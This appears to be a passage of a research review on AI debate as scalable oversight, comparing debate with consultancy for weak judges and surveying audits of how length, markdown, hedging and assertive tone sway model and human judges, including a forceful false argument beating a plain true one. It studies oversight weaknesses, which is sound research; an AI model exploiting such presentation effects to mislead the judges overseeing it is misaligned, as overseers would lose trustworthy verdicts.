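Elasky and colleagues compared proposer–critic debate with open consultancy. In the debate, the critic is a second copy of the proposer. It may agree or disagree with the proposer's solution, and the two then exchange rebuttals. In open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. The judge is a weaker model that sees the whole problem and the whole solution.

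The first version of the work covered 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added about 740 competition mathematics problems. The table gives the results for all eight combinations of task and models. The numbers in the names of the Qwen models and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, are sizes in billions of parameters. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right solutions that the judge accepts and the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. Macro-F1 gains are in hundredths, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

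| Task | Debaters / judge | Macro-F1 gain | Accuracy gain | Balanced accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) | +13.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +15.5 | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) | +6.3 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +6.4 | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) | +5.8 |
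| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) | +2.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +14.0 | +7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) | +14.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +1.4 | +1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) | +1.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) | −0.7 |

Five of the eight accuracy gains are significant. The other three, for the weaker Qwen pair on both tasks and for gpt-oss on code, are not, though small true gains could have gone undetected. In the first version, the improvement came mostly from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. Those endorsements fell by 7 to 10 points, while rejections of right solutions hardly changed. A critic can point to a test input on which the program fails, or to a grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule, and the judge can check it.

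The size of debate's gain depends on the baseline here as much as it did in the reading tests. Elasky and colleagues also had judges assess the bare solution, with no defence from the proposer and no critic. Full debate beat this baseline by 15 to 19 hundredths of macro-F1 on logic, and on code for the larger Qwen pair. On mathematics, debate scored 5 hundredths higher than the bare solution for the larger Qwen pair, the same for gpt-oss, and 5 hundredths lower for the smaller Qwen pair. For all three pairs, the proposer's defence had made the judge worse than if it had seen only the solution, so some of debate's apparent gain came from undoing that harm. The researchers read transcripts and found that a one-sided defence led judges into false agreement.

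The wording of the judge's instructions also had a large effect on the debate gain. The original instructions for the code problems told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example independently. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar clauses, the larger Qwen pair's macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while its debate score barely changed, so the gain fell from 0.14 to 0.07. They consider the lower figure more robust. Using the 122-billion-parameter model as the judge with the original instructions cut the gain to 0.03, again because consultancy improved.

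Extra computation doesn't explain the gain on code. Adding a second consultant, who solved the problem independently and defended its own solution, did not significantly help the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller one worse. But judges didn't need the rebuttals. They did about as well with only the solution and the critic's first statement as with the full debate.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. A critic can fail the first condition even if it is better than the judge at solving problems and better at checking solutions than at producing them. Both were true of the critic in every pairing, yet two of the original five pairings showed no gain. In those two, the critic classified solutions no better than the judge did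 when the judge saw only the solution.

To examine the second condition, the researchers recorded how often judges had done some verification of their own when they reached a correct verdict. In the three pairings that gained accuracy, judges had done so in 78% to 100% of these cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% of cases in the two consultancy formats, but in only 16% to 31% when a critic was present, because it tended to only summarise what the critic had written.

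The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is only a reasonable hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings. The two conditions held or failed together in every pairing, so we can't tell from the data which one matters. The pairings that gained accuracy were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the whole pattern.

The paper and the later post also differ somewhat on what successful judges do. In the paper, judges in the pairings that gained verified nearly everything, but their macro-F1 was within 0.03 of the critic's. The post describes the judge's behaviour as probably "just rubber stamping". For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, meaning the share of solutions of a given kind that it identified, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics are presumably wrong on harder problems, so the critic's influence doesn't explain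 all of that drop. Still, a judge that does no better than its critic adds little. Judge and critic also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may well share blind spots.

### Whether macro-F1 exaggerates the gain

A commenter on the post, whom the researchers address as Julian, objected that macro-F1 gives a judge a higher score for balanced verdicts even if it can't tell which solutions are right. Suppose half the solutions are right and the judge guesses. Its macro-F1 is 0.50 if it accepts 50% of all solutions and about 0.40 if it accepts 90%, though its accuracy is 50% either way. (The comment gave 0.18 for the second case, which is too low by the usual formula.) Consultants tend to get the judge to agree with them and critics reduce that agreement, so debate could raise macro-F1 without helping the judge tell right solutions from wrong ones.

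Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that macro-F1 depends on how often the judge accepts answers, but still preferred it to accuracy, which rewards a judge for accepting everything. They then estimated how much of the gain this dependence could explain. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Judges accepting solutions at random at those rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 0.01. The actual gain was 0.14.

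The researchers' other check used Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing that equals the share of right solutions accepted plus the share of wrong solutions rejected, minus one. A judge who guesses scores zero on average, however often it accepts solutions. They report that debate's advantage on J was significant in the same five pairings. This doesn't add to the evidence from balanced accuracy, because J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two always give the same result. Either measure is enough to show that the judges in those five pairings weren't just guessing in a more balanced way.

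These checks don't rule out one version of the objection, which is that a judge with some real ability can raise its balanced accuracy just by becoming more sceptical. Suppose a judge accepts 98% of right solutions and 80% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 59%. On the standard model of such decisions, the same judge with a stricter threshold might accept 89% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy would then be about 70%, although it can't tell right from wrong any better than before. A stricter threshold would normally make the judge reject more right solutions too. On code and logic, debate led judges to accept fewer wrong solutions while rejecting almost no more right ones, so the critics there do seem to have provided real information.

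The reply therefore establishes that debate helped, but the objection about the size of the gain was fair. On mathematics, the larger Qwen pair gained 0.155 in macro-F1 but only 2.5 percentage points in accuracy, or about 18 more correct verdicts in 738. Across all the pairings, the significant accuracy gains range from 2.5 to 10.9 points.

The same commenter doubted that this was debate, because a critic who is free to agree is closer to an assistant grader than an opponent. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version is collaborative, and they plan to test both collaborative and adversarial versions under training. The difference matters for presentation because a critic that doesn't need to win has less reason to write persuasively. In *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine how far debate in ordinary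 prose can serve as oversight.

### The gains side by side

In four studies, debate made human judges about nine or ten points more accurate than consultancy did. The gain was smaller for climate claims and for GPT-4's weak debates in 2023. On questions with no hidden text, people improved on their own earlier answers by about seven points in one study and ten in the other. A ten-point loss from presentation would cancel most or all of the human gain here too. No single threshold would work for model judges, whose results range from a gain of 28 points to a loss of 25.

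In the table, "before debate" refers to the same judges' answers before they read the debate. The row for 324 people pools the three groups in the study by Carro and colleagues, including the 92 people in the row above it. Elasky and colleagues published the differences in accuracy but not the accuracies themselves.

| Study and task | Judges | Comparison condition | Accuracy there | Accuracy in debate | Debate gain (points) |
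|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, reading, one turn | 194 people | Story and extracts | 73.3% | 71.7% | −1.6 |
| Parrish and colleagues, reading, two turns | 16 people | Story and extracts | 74.8% | 72.2% | −2.6 |
| Michael and colleagues, reading, human debaters | 19 people | Consultancy | 74% | 84% | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues, reading, GPT-4 debaters | Drawn from the same 19 people | Consultancy | 80% | 78% | −2 |
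| Khan and colleagues, reading | 21 people | Consultancy | 78% | 88% | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues, reading | 21 people | Judge alone | 60% | 88% | +28 |
| Khan and colleagues, reading | GPT-4 Turbo | Consultancy | 54% | 76% | +22 |
| Khan and colleagues, reading | GPT-4 Turbo | Judge alone | 48% | 76% | +28 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19 | 51 people (68 in consultancy) | Consultancy | 60.0% | 70.1% | +10.1 |
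| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19 | 51 people | Before debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19 | Qwen2.5-7B | Consultancy | 51.7% | 70.7% | +19.0 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, climate | People | Consultancy | – | – | about +4 |
| Carro and colleagues, science | 92 people (80 in consultancy) | Consultancy | 48.8% | 57.6% | +8.9 |
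| Carro and colleagues, science | 92 people | Before debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, science | 324 people | Before debate | 48.5% | 58.6% | +10.2 |
| Carro and colleagues, science | GPT-5.2 | Before debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Carro and colleagues, science | Claude Sonnet 4 | Before debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, science | Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 76.6% | 78.9% | +2.4 |
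| Carro and colleagues, science | Three small open models | Before debate | 68% to 74% | 48% to 63% | −10 to −25 |
| Elasky and colleagues, logic | Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 | Open consultancy | – | – | +10.8, +10.9 |
| Elasky and colleagues, mathematics | Three open models | Open consultancy | – | – | +1.5 to +5.0 |
| Elasky and colleagues, code | Three open models | Open consultancy | – | – | +0.6 to +7.6 |

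## How far length and formatting move verdicts

Many of the debate gains so far come from experiments that gave both sides the same length limit, which don't test what happens when one side writes much more than the other. Most of the evidence on one-sided length and formatting comes from outside debate, mainly from audits in which language models compare two chatbot answers. Of three audits from 2026, one found that length had almost no effect, another found that some models strongly prefer longer answers, and the third found that the newest models penalise padding. Formatting moved model judges more than length did in the one audit that tested both.

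### Adding words without adding content

Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found in controlled experiments that length affects model judges by changing how much information an answer contains. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses statistics to try to remove the effect of length from AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a model judge compares chatbots' answers. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the difference in length and other features, then uses the regression to estimate what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. This correction raised AlpacaEval's correlation with the votes of people on the website Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, so length probably influenced the uncorrected judge more than it influenced the voters. But a correction like this can also remove credit that a longer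 answer earned by containing more information.

A more direct method is to lengthen an answer without adding information, as when debater B restates the point about the shaking hand for three paragraphs. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a model write 50 such pairs, with short answers averaging 64 words and expanded versions averaging 178. The expanded versions were supposed to elaborate without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie.

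Soumik also ran the opposite test on 25 long answers, cutting each at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. The longer version is more complete, so a judge should prefer it. This truncation test checks whether a judge notices missing content, but it can't detect length bias by itself, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score. A judge that prefers the complete answer here but is neutral about the expanded one in the other test is responding to content, while one that prefers the longer answer in both tests is probably responding at least partly to length.

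### What a score of 0.1 means in each audit

The audits report length effects on three different scales. Soumik's bias score is

*b* = P(judge prefers the longer answer) − P(judge prefers the shorter answer).

Ties count for neither side. A score of 0.1 means that out of 100 verdicts, the longer answer wins ten more than the shorter one. If we split the ties evenly, the verdict shift is always half the score, so here the longer answer wins 55% of the time instead of 50%, a shift of 5 percentage points.

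In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) calculated the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. At a correlation of 0.1, length accounts for 1% of the variation in verdicts. If each side wins about half the time, that means an answer's chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra length relative to its rival.

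Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured the share of verdicts that changed when they padded an answer, then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the original prompt again. They call the difference the excess. An excess of 0.1 means padding changed ten verdicts in 100 beyond those chance would change. Changes in both directions count, so the verdict shift is at most 10 points. The excess can be slightly too low, because chance sometimes reverses a change that padding caused. If padding alone would change 20 verdicts in 100 and chance would change 10, about 26 change in total and the excess is 0.16.

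### Expanded answers

Norman and colleagues tested 21 models from nine providers on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between existing chatbot answers, without padding any of the answers. The largest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, or about half a point per standard deviation of length. All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21 models, so the two audits can be compared directly. The table shows Soumik's scores with a minimal prompt and with a longer one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and marks on several criteria. With the longer prompt, Soumik also presented each pair in both orders.

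| Judge | Correlation in Norman and colleagues | Expansion score, minimal prompt | Verdict shift, minimal prompt | Expansion score, longer prompt | Complete answer chosen, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +22 points | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +20 points | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +12 points | +0.36 | 100% |
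| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | −2 points | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | −6 points | +0.14 | 100% |

Soumik concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length, GPT-4o is neutral, and Claude prefers concise answers. The evidence about Claude is weak, because its score of −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts in 50 and became positive under the longer prompt. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on each score could be as large as 0.28, depending on how many verdicts were ties. With the minimal prompt, only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clearly above zero.

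In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original answer. Soumik's score counts a preference for whichever answer was longer, so in those pairs it doesn't measure a preference for added filler.

The first version of *Judging the Judges* overlooked these 16 pairs and assumed that the longer answer was always in the same position. It reported that every model preferred concise answers. The June 2026 version still has a sentence saying so, although the corrected scores contradict it.

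### Padded answers and the newest models

Lukassen and colleagues used 500 mathematics and science questions. Each had two correct answers, one clear and coherent and the other rambling, full of slang, or needlessly formal. GPT-4 Turbo padded one of the two with redundant sentences, under instructions to add no information and keep the style. The judges were told to pick the better answer and not to let length influence them. The table shows how often they picked the clearer one.

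| Judge | No padding | Less clear answer padded | Clearer answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, rewarded padding wherever it appeared. The five models from 2026 penalized it, and the clearer answer lost between 10 and 19 points when it was padded. CALM, the earlier benchmark from which Lukassen and colleagues took most of their tests, padded only the worse answer. A judge biased against padding looks perfectly robust in that test, because its bias favours the right verdict.

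Whether this penalty for redundancy is a bias is debatable. Both answers were correct, and one was better because it was clearer. Redundant sentences make an answer less clear, so a judge may be right to mark it down. The falls in the last column are therefore not losses of accuracy in the sense used for debate, where one answer is right and the other is wrong.

The contests were also very uneven, which makes the shifts smaller. If a judge picks the clearer answer 97% of the time, a push of 0.5 in log-odds towards the other answer would shift that rate by only 2 percentage points, compared with 12 in an even contest. Judges could therefore have a moderate preference for length even though the results in the middle column barely changed, but the last column makes this unlikely for the 2026 models.

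Lukassen and colleagues show more directly that close contests matter, using eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. Across most of the twelve bias tests in the audit, altering the prompt reversed 30% of the verdicts these models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. Padding the clearer answer produced a clear bias in only three of the eight, compared with all five of the 2026 language models.

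Using several judges would only partly offset the effect of padding, because padding tends to change their verdicts on the same questions. When padding the clearer answer changed one 2026 model's verdict, it also changed another's 46% of the time, compared with 10% when the first model's verdict stayed the same.

### Why the audits disagree

Norman and colleagues found a much smaller effect of length than Soumik did. The main difference between the two audits is that Norman and colleagues used answers as chatbots had written them, so length varied along with quality, style and content. A preference for length could have been hidden if the longer answers happened to be worse in other ways, so a correlation near zero in that audit doesn't show that padding has no effect. Differences between model generations can't explain the gap, since the same five models appear in both audits. Llama has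 one of the lowest correlations with length in Norman and colleagues' audit and the strongest preference for it in Soumik's.

Their correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, even if length had no effect. All 21 values are closer to zero than that, between 0.0004 and 0.0103. Some similarity is expected because the judges rated the same answers, but the values are still very tightly clustered. This could be a coincidence, or the calculation may have cancelled out part of the effect, for example by combining verdicts from both presentation orders without tracking which answer came first. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one prompt and one measure, and that their result doesn't show that verbosity bias has been solved.

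GPT-4o, the only judge tested by both Soumik and Lukassen and colleagues, hardly reacted to extra words with either study's basic prompt. The studies' other judges come from different generations, so newer models may have learned to penalize filler. The filler also differed, since Soumik's expansions elaborated on very short answers, which a reader might welcome, while Lukassen and colleagues asked for redundancy. Their instruction to ignore length may also have made judges more sensitive to padding. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of filler on the same judges with the same prompt, so we can't tell how much each difference matters.

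Obvious repetition probably no longer helps an answer when the newest models are judging, and it may well hurt. Elaboration that looks useful may still help. It shifted the verdicts of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 20 points when the two answers were otherwise equal.

### Headings, lists and bold type

Soumik also tested formatting, using 50 pairs with one version in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type, and one in plain prose. The content was meant to be identical, but a model wrote both versions, so small differences may remain. The score works like the length score, so a positive number means that the judge chose markdown more often than prose.

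The first version of the audit reported style bias between 0.76 and 0.92, but it always showed the markdown answer first. The latest version also shows each pair in the opposite order and averages the two results, which gives scores from 0.10 to 0.76. To check whether markdown is simply easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs without knowing which position would hold the markdown version.

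| Judge | Markdown score | Verdict shift | Markdown chosen in the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +38 points | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +36 points | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +34 points | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +20 points | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +5 points | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | 57% |

Even Llama's 20-point shift is twice the accuracy gain that human judges usually get from debate. But it would reduce accuracy by that much only if the contests were close and the wrong side alone used markdown.

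The human comparison is too small to support many conclusions about people in general. The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what guessing would produce, and one of them was the audit's author. The 57% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points. Even so, the gap between 57% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is too large to be explained by the sample size.

The effect of formatting depended heavily on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time, and on factual questions the five judges' scores ranged from 0.40 to 1.00. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. Soumik suggests that structure may help readers follow technical answers, so some of the preference could be reasonable. Because the test changed headings, lists and bold type together, it can't show which of them mattered.

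Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. The same prompt change raised GPT-4o's preference for expanded answers from −0.04 to +0.26, so a prompt that reduces one presentation effect can increase another. To avoid the formatting effect, Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them.

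### Votes by people on Chatbot Arena

The largest body of evidence about people comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted the site's rankings for length and markdown, and the order of the models changed. Arena, which now runs the site, reports in its current account of the analysis that length was the dominant style factor and markdown features had only secondary effects. Soumik found the reverse for model judges, though the Arena voters were comparing answers that also differed in content.

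*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later extension by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, adds emoji and sentiment to the analysis. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a second leaderboard based on people's votes, which controls for length, markdown and each answer's loading time.

These adjustments use a regression in which

log-odds that A beats B = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *γz*.

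Here *s* is each model's general strength, *z* is how much longer A's answer is than B's on a standardised scale, and *γ* is the length coefficient. Each markdown feature has its own term of the same form. Suppose, for illustration, that *γ* is 0.25 and A's answer is one standard unit longer. If the models are equally strong, A's chance of winning is σ(0.25), or 56.2%, which is about 6 points above even. A markdown feature with a coefficient a tenth as large, 0.025, would move an even contest by 0.6 points.

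A coefficient like this doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. The regression accounts for how good each model is on average, but a model's longer answers may also be more thorough than its shorter ones, and voters may be rewarding that. Arena acknowledges the same problem in its post on sentiment, which describes the analysis as observational and notes that positive wording may go along with better answers. The length coefficient therefore probably overstates how much padding alone would sway votes.

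Parrish and colleagues measured a slight preference for longer arguments in their reading test, but this result has the same weakness. No one has yet run a large experiment that pads one side's text and measures how people react.

### What changes when an opponent replies

All the new figures in this section come from general chat answers or short answers to mathematics and science questions, with no rebuttals. Debate judges also have a different task from chat judges, because they have to decide which answer is true, and formatting and repetition have no bearing on that. Chat judges decide which answer is better, so they can reasonably take thoroughness and layout into account. The instructions that Lukassen and colleagues used list depth and level of detail among the criteria.

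An opponent can also respond to padding. In the lighthouse debate, A could point out that B's three paragraphs all rest on the shaking hand, then quote the line about the sister's illness. That should weaken any impression that B has more evidence. But length could help B more in a debate than in a chat comparison if B uses it to make more claims than A has room to answer. A padding test wouldn't detect this effect, which would come from content as well as presentation.

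Rebuttal seems less useful against formatting, because layout isn't a claim that an opponent can refute. But the opponent can copy the format, and the advantage should mostly disappear once both sides use headings and lists. Debaters trained to win have an incentive to find the length and layout their judge prefers. Organisers can prevent much of this by giving both sides the same word limit, as Khan and colleagues did, and removing markdown before the judge reads the debate.

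We can't tell from the audits or the votes how large the remaining effect is once an opponent has replied. Liu and colleagues tested this more directly with debates in which they made one side verbose.

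## How far confident wording and tone move verdicts

A word limit and plain text remove most differences in length and layout, but one side can still sound surer than the other. Most model judges tested so far mark answers down for hedging, and small models do so heavily. Hedging seems to hurt an answer more than assertive wording helps it, and emotional wording tends to hurt the side that uses it. An October 2026 study suggests that much of the apparent effect of a persuasive tone comes from giving any plausible argument at all.

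### Three things called confidence

In the lighthouse debate, B could hedge by writing that the letter "may have" shocked the keeper, or state a probability, such as a 70% chance that the keeper didn't know. B could instead write assertively, like an expert who finds the matter obvious, without mentioning certainty.

A hedge weakens the claim itself, so a judge who gives a hedged argument less weight isn't necessarily biased. A stated probability is more precise, and a judge can check it over many debates by seeing whether about 70% of a debater's 70% claims turn out right. An assertive tone can't be checked this way, and it reveals little about how certain a model is. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.064 between the assertiveness of models' explanations and the models' internal certainty. A trained model scored the assertiveness, but its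 scores correlated fairly well with people's impressions (0.55).

The experiments below vary hedges, confident phrases and manner. None varies a stated probability, so they can't show how much one would change a judge's verdict.

### Hedges and confident phrases

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark, which is the main test of hedging. The researchers had GPT-4o insert common phrases into existing answers, either hedges such as "I'm not sure" or expressions of confidence such as "very confidently". People then checked that the results read naturally.

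In the first part, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and one of 2,000 answers, and marked that answer right or wrong. Hedges made GPT-4o reject more answers, both right and wrong. Its accuracy on right answers fell by 19.0 points for those written by GPT-4 and by 6.6 points for those written by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Its accuracy on wrong answers rose by 6.5 and 5.2 points, respectively. Most of the answers were right, so overall accuracy fell by about ten points, roughly as much as human judges usually gain from debate. Confident phrases changed GPT-4o's accuracy by less than two points in every group.

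Some of these rejections are understandable, because one of the hedges was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could take as a refusal to answer. The effect also varied a lot between judges. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GPT-4's right answers fell by 47.2 points, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose by 2.0.

The second part is closer to debate because judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to each of 823 instructions. They saw each pair in both orders. The last column of the table estimates how far a hedge would move the same judge if it were otherwise equally likely to choose either answer. This estimate is only approximate because it averages the two changes in log-odds and treats all the pairs as equally hard.

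| Judge | Accuracy, no added phrases | Hedge on the right answer | Hedge on the wrong answer | Estimated loss for the hedged side in an even contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 15 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 13 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 24 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 22 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 31 points |

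GPT-4o's five-point loss looks small mainly because most of the contests were easy. The loss is unlikely to be due to chance, since 5.3% of GPT-4o's verdicts changed from right to wrong and only 0.3% changed from wrong to right.

In another test, the answers were closer in quality. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%, a drop of about 36 points.

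Confident phrases didn't help in the paired test either. GPT-4o chose the right answer slightly less often when that answer contained a confident phrase, and slightly more often when the wrong answer did. The other four judges also preferred plain wording. With these judges, B would gain more by deleting the hedge "may have" than by adding "unquestionably".

When both answers contained hedges, no judge's accuracy changed by more than four points. The danger in a debate is therefore that only one side hedges, and that side could easily be the honest one. A debater who reports evidence accurately will sometimes have to write that a passage suggests something, while an opponent who only wants to win can write that it proves the opposite. Debaters also argue for assigned sides, so they may not believe what they write even when they don't hedge.

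All five judges in EMBER date from 2024 or earlier. The larger models were generally less sensitive to hedges, so current models may well be more robust, but EMBER's results can't confirm that.

### Making one side more assertive

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had a judge choose between two summaries of the same document. In most experiments, the summaries were paraphrases written by one model, so the judge should have had no reason to prefer either. They then rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts, and measured how much more often the judge chose it.

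The five judges were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from older generations. With a standard prompt, which asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, the assertive summary's chance of winning rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Padding one summary with redundant text produced the same range. These shifts are much smaller than the estimated effects of hedging in the table, although the judges and tasks were different.

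When a second prompt asked judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, the shift rose to between 8 and 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues think that criteria such as fluency led judges to give too much credit for an assertive tone. But the prompt also made ties more common. Judges called ties in 71% to 84% of cases with unmodified summaries, compared with almost none under the standard prompt. If the assertive side gained mainly from former ties, splitting ties evenly would cut the shift to about 4 to 7 points, so the criteria may not have made the judges any more biased.

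The third prompt nearly eliminated the effect of assertive wording, which moved verdicts by at most 2 points. Judges had to write notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and then base their scores and verdict only on those notes, which they could not change. This looks like a useful precaution for debate, where judges could list the evidence before choosing a side. However, these judges also called ties in 82% to 94% of cases with unmodified summaries. Debate judges have to pick a winner, so the prompt might protect them less.

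Tapwal and colleagues also counted any loss of votes by the assertive side as no change, so random variation can only push their measure upwards. They give no confidence intervals. The 4-point shift for the least affected judge could be little more than noise, but a shift of 11 points is harder to explain that way.

### How people respond to hedged and assertive text

People also seem to miss more errors in assertive writing. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models had hidden instructions to write either as authorities on the subject or as cautious writers unfamiliar with it. One group of online workers marked errors, another rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive the text was. The researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each type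 of error.

Workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive text and narrower for cautious text. Workers reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language didn't have this effect on the workers' error counts.

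This is fairly good evidence that an assertive manner affects people's judgments of accuracy, because the researchers compared those judgments with their own checks. But models told to be cautious also refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from their main analysis, but the remaining answers still differed in length and content as well as manner. The researchers also acknowledge that their own ratings may not be strictly unbiased.

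Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings, compared with 0.53 for complexity. These correlations are weaker evidence of bias because assertive answers may really have been better, or people may have perceived good answers as more assertive.

Hedges can also change whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives the following rates for different opening phrases:

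| Phrase before the answer | Share relying on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With a sample that small, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, though the difference between 4% and 96% is too large to be chance.

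EMBER found that confident or hedged wording had almost no effect on human judges. Nine annotators judged 100 answers, each written in three versions, with three annotators per version. Their accuracy was 87.3% with no added phrases, 87.3% with confident phrases and 87.0% with hedges. With only 300 judgments per version, the test could have missed a change of a few points, but a bias as strong as GPT-4o's would have lowered accuracy by about ten points.

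The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. EMBER's annotators had a reference answer, so they only needed to check whether an answer matched it. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer has to judge how likely it is to be right, and the speaker's expressed certainty is a reasonable clue. A debate judge with no access to the story is in a similar position. But the 92-point range doesn't measure a shift in debate verdicts, because relying on one answer is different from choosing between two, and a second debater would give the judge other information to consider.

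### A forceful falsehood against a plain truth

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one model explain the correct answer to a question neutrally while another argued forcefully and emotionally for a false one. A third model chose between them. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. All three roles used the same model or model family, and the five models tested had 3 to 14 billion parameters.

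Agarwal and Khanna call the share of questions on which the judge chose the false answer the persuasion override rate. They also calculated a version weighted by the judge's confidence in its verdict:

weighted rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence in all verdicts.

Confidence here is the judge's rating out of five, as a fraction, multiplied by a second estimate based on the probabilities the model assigns to each verdict. For example, a rating of four and an estimate of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

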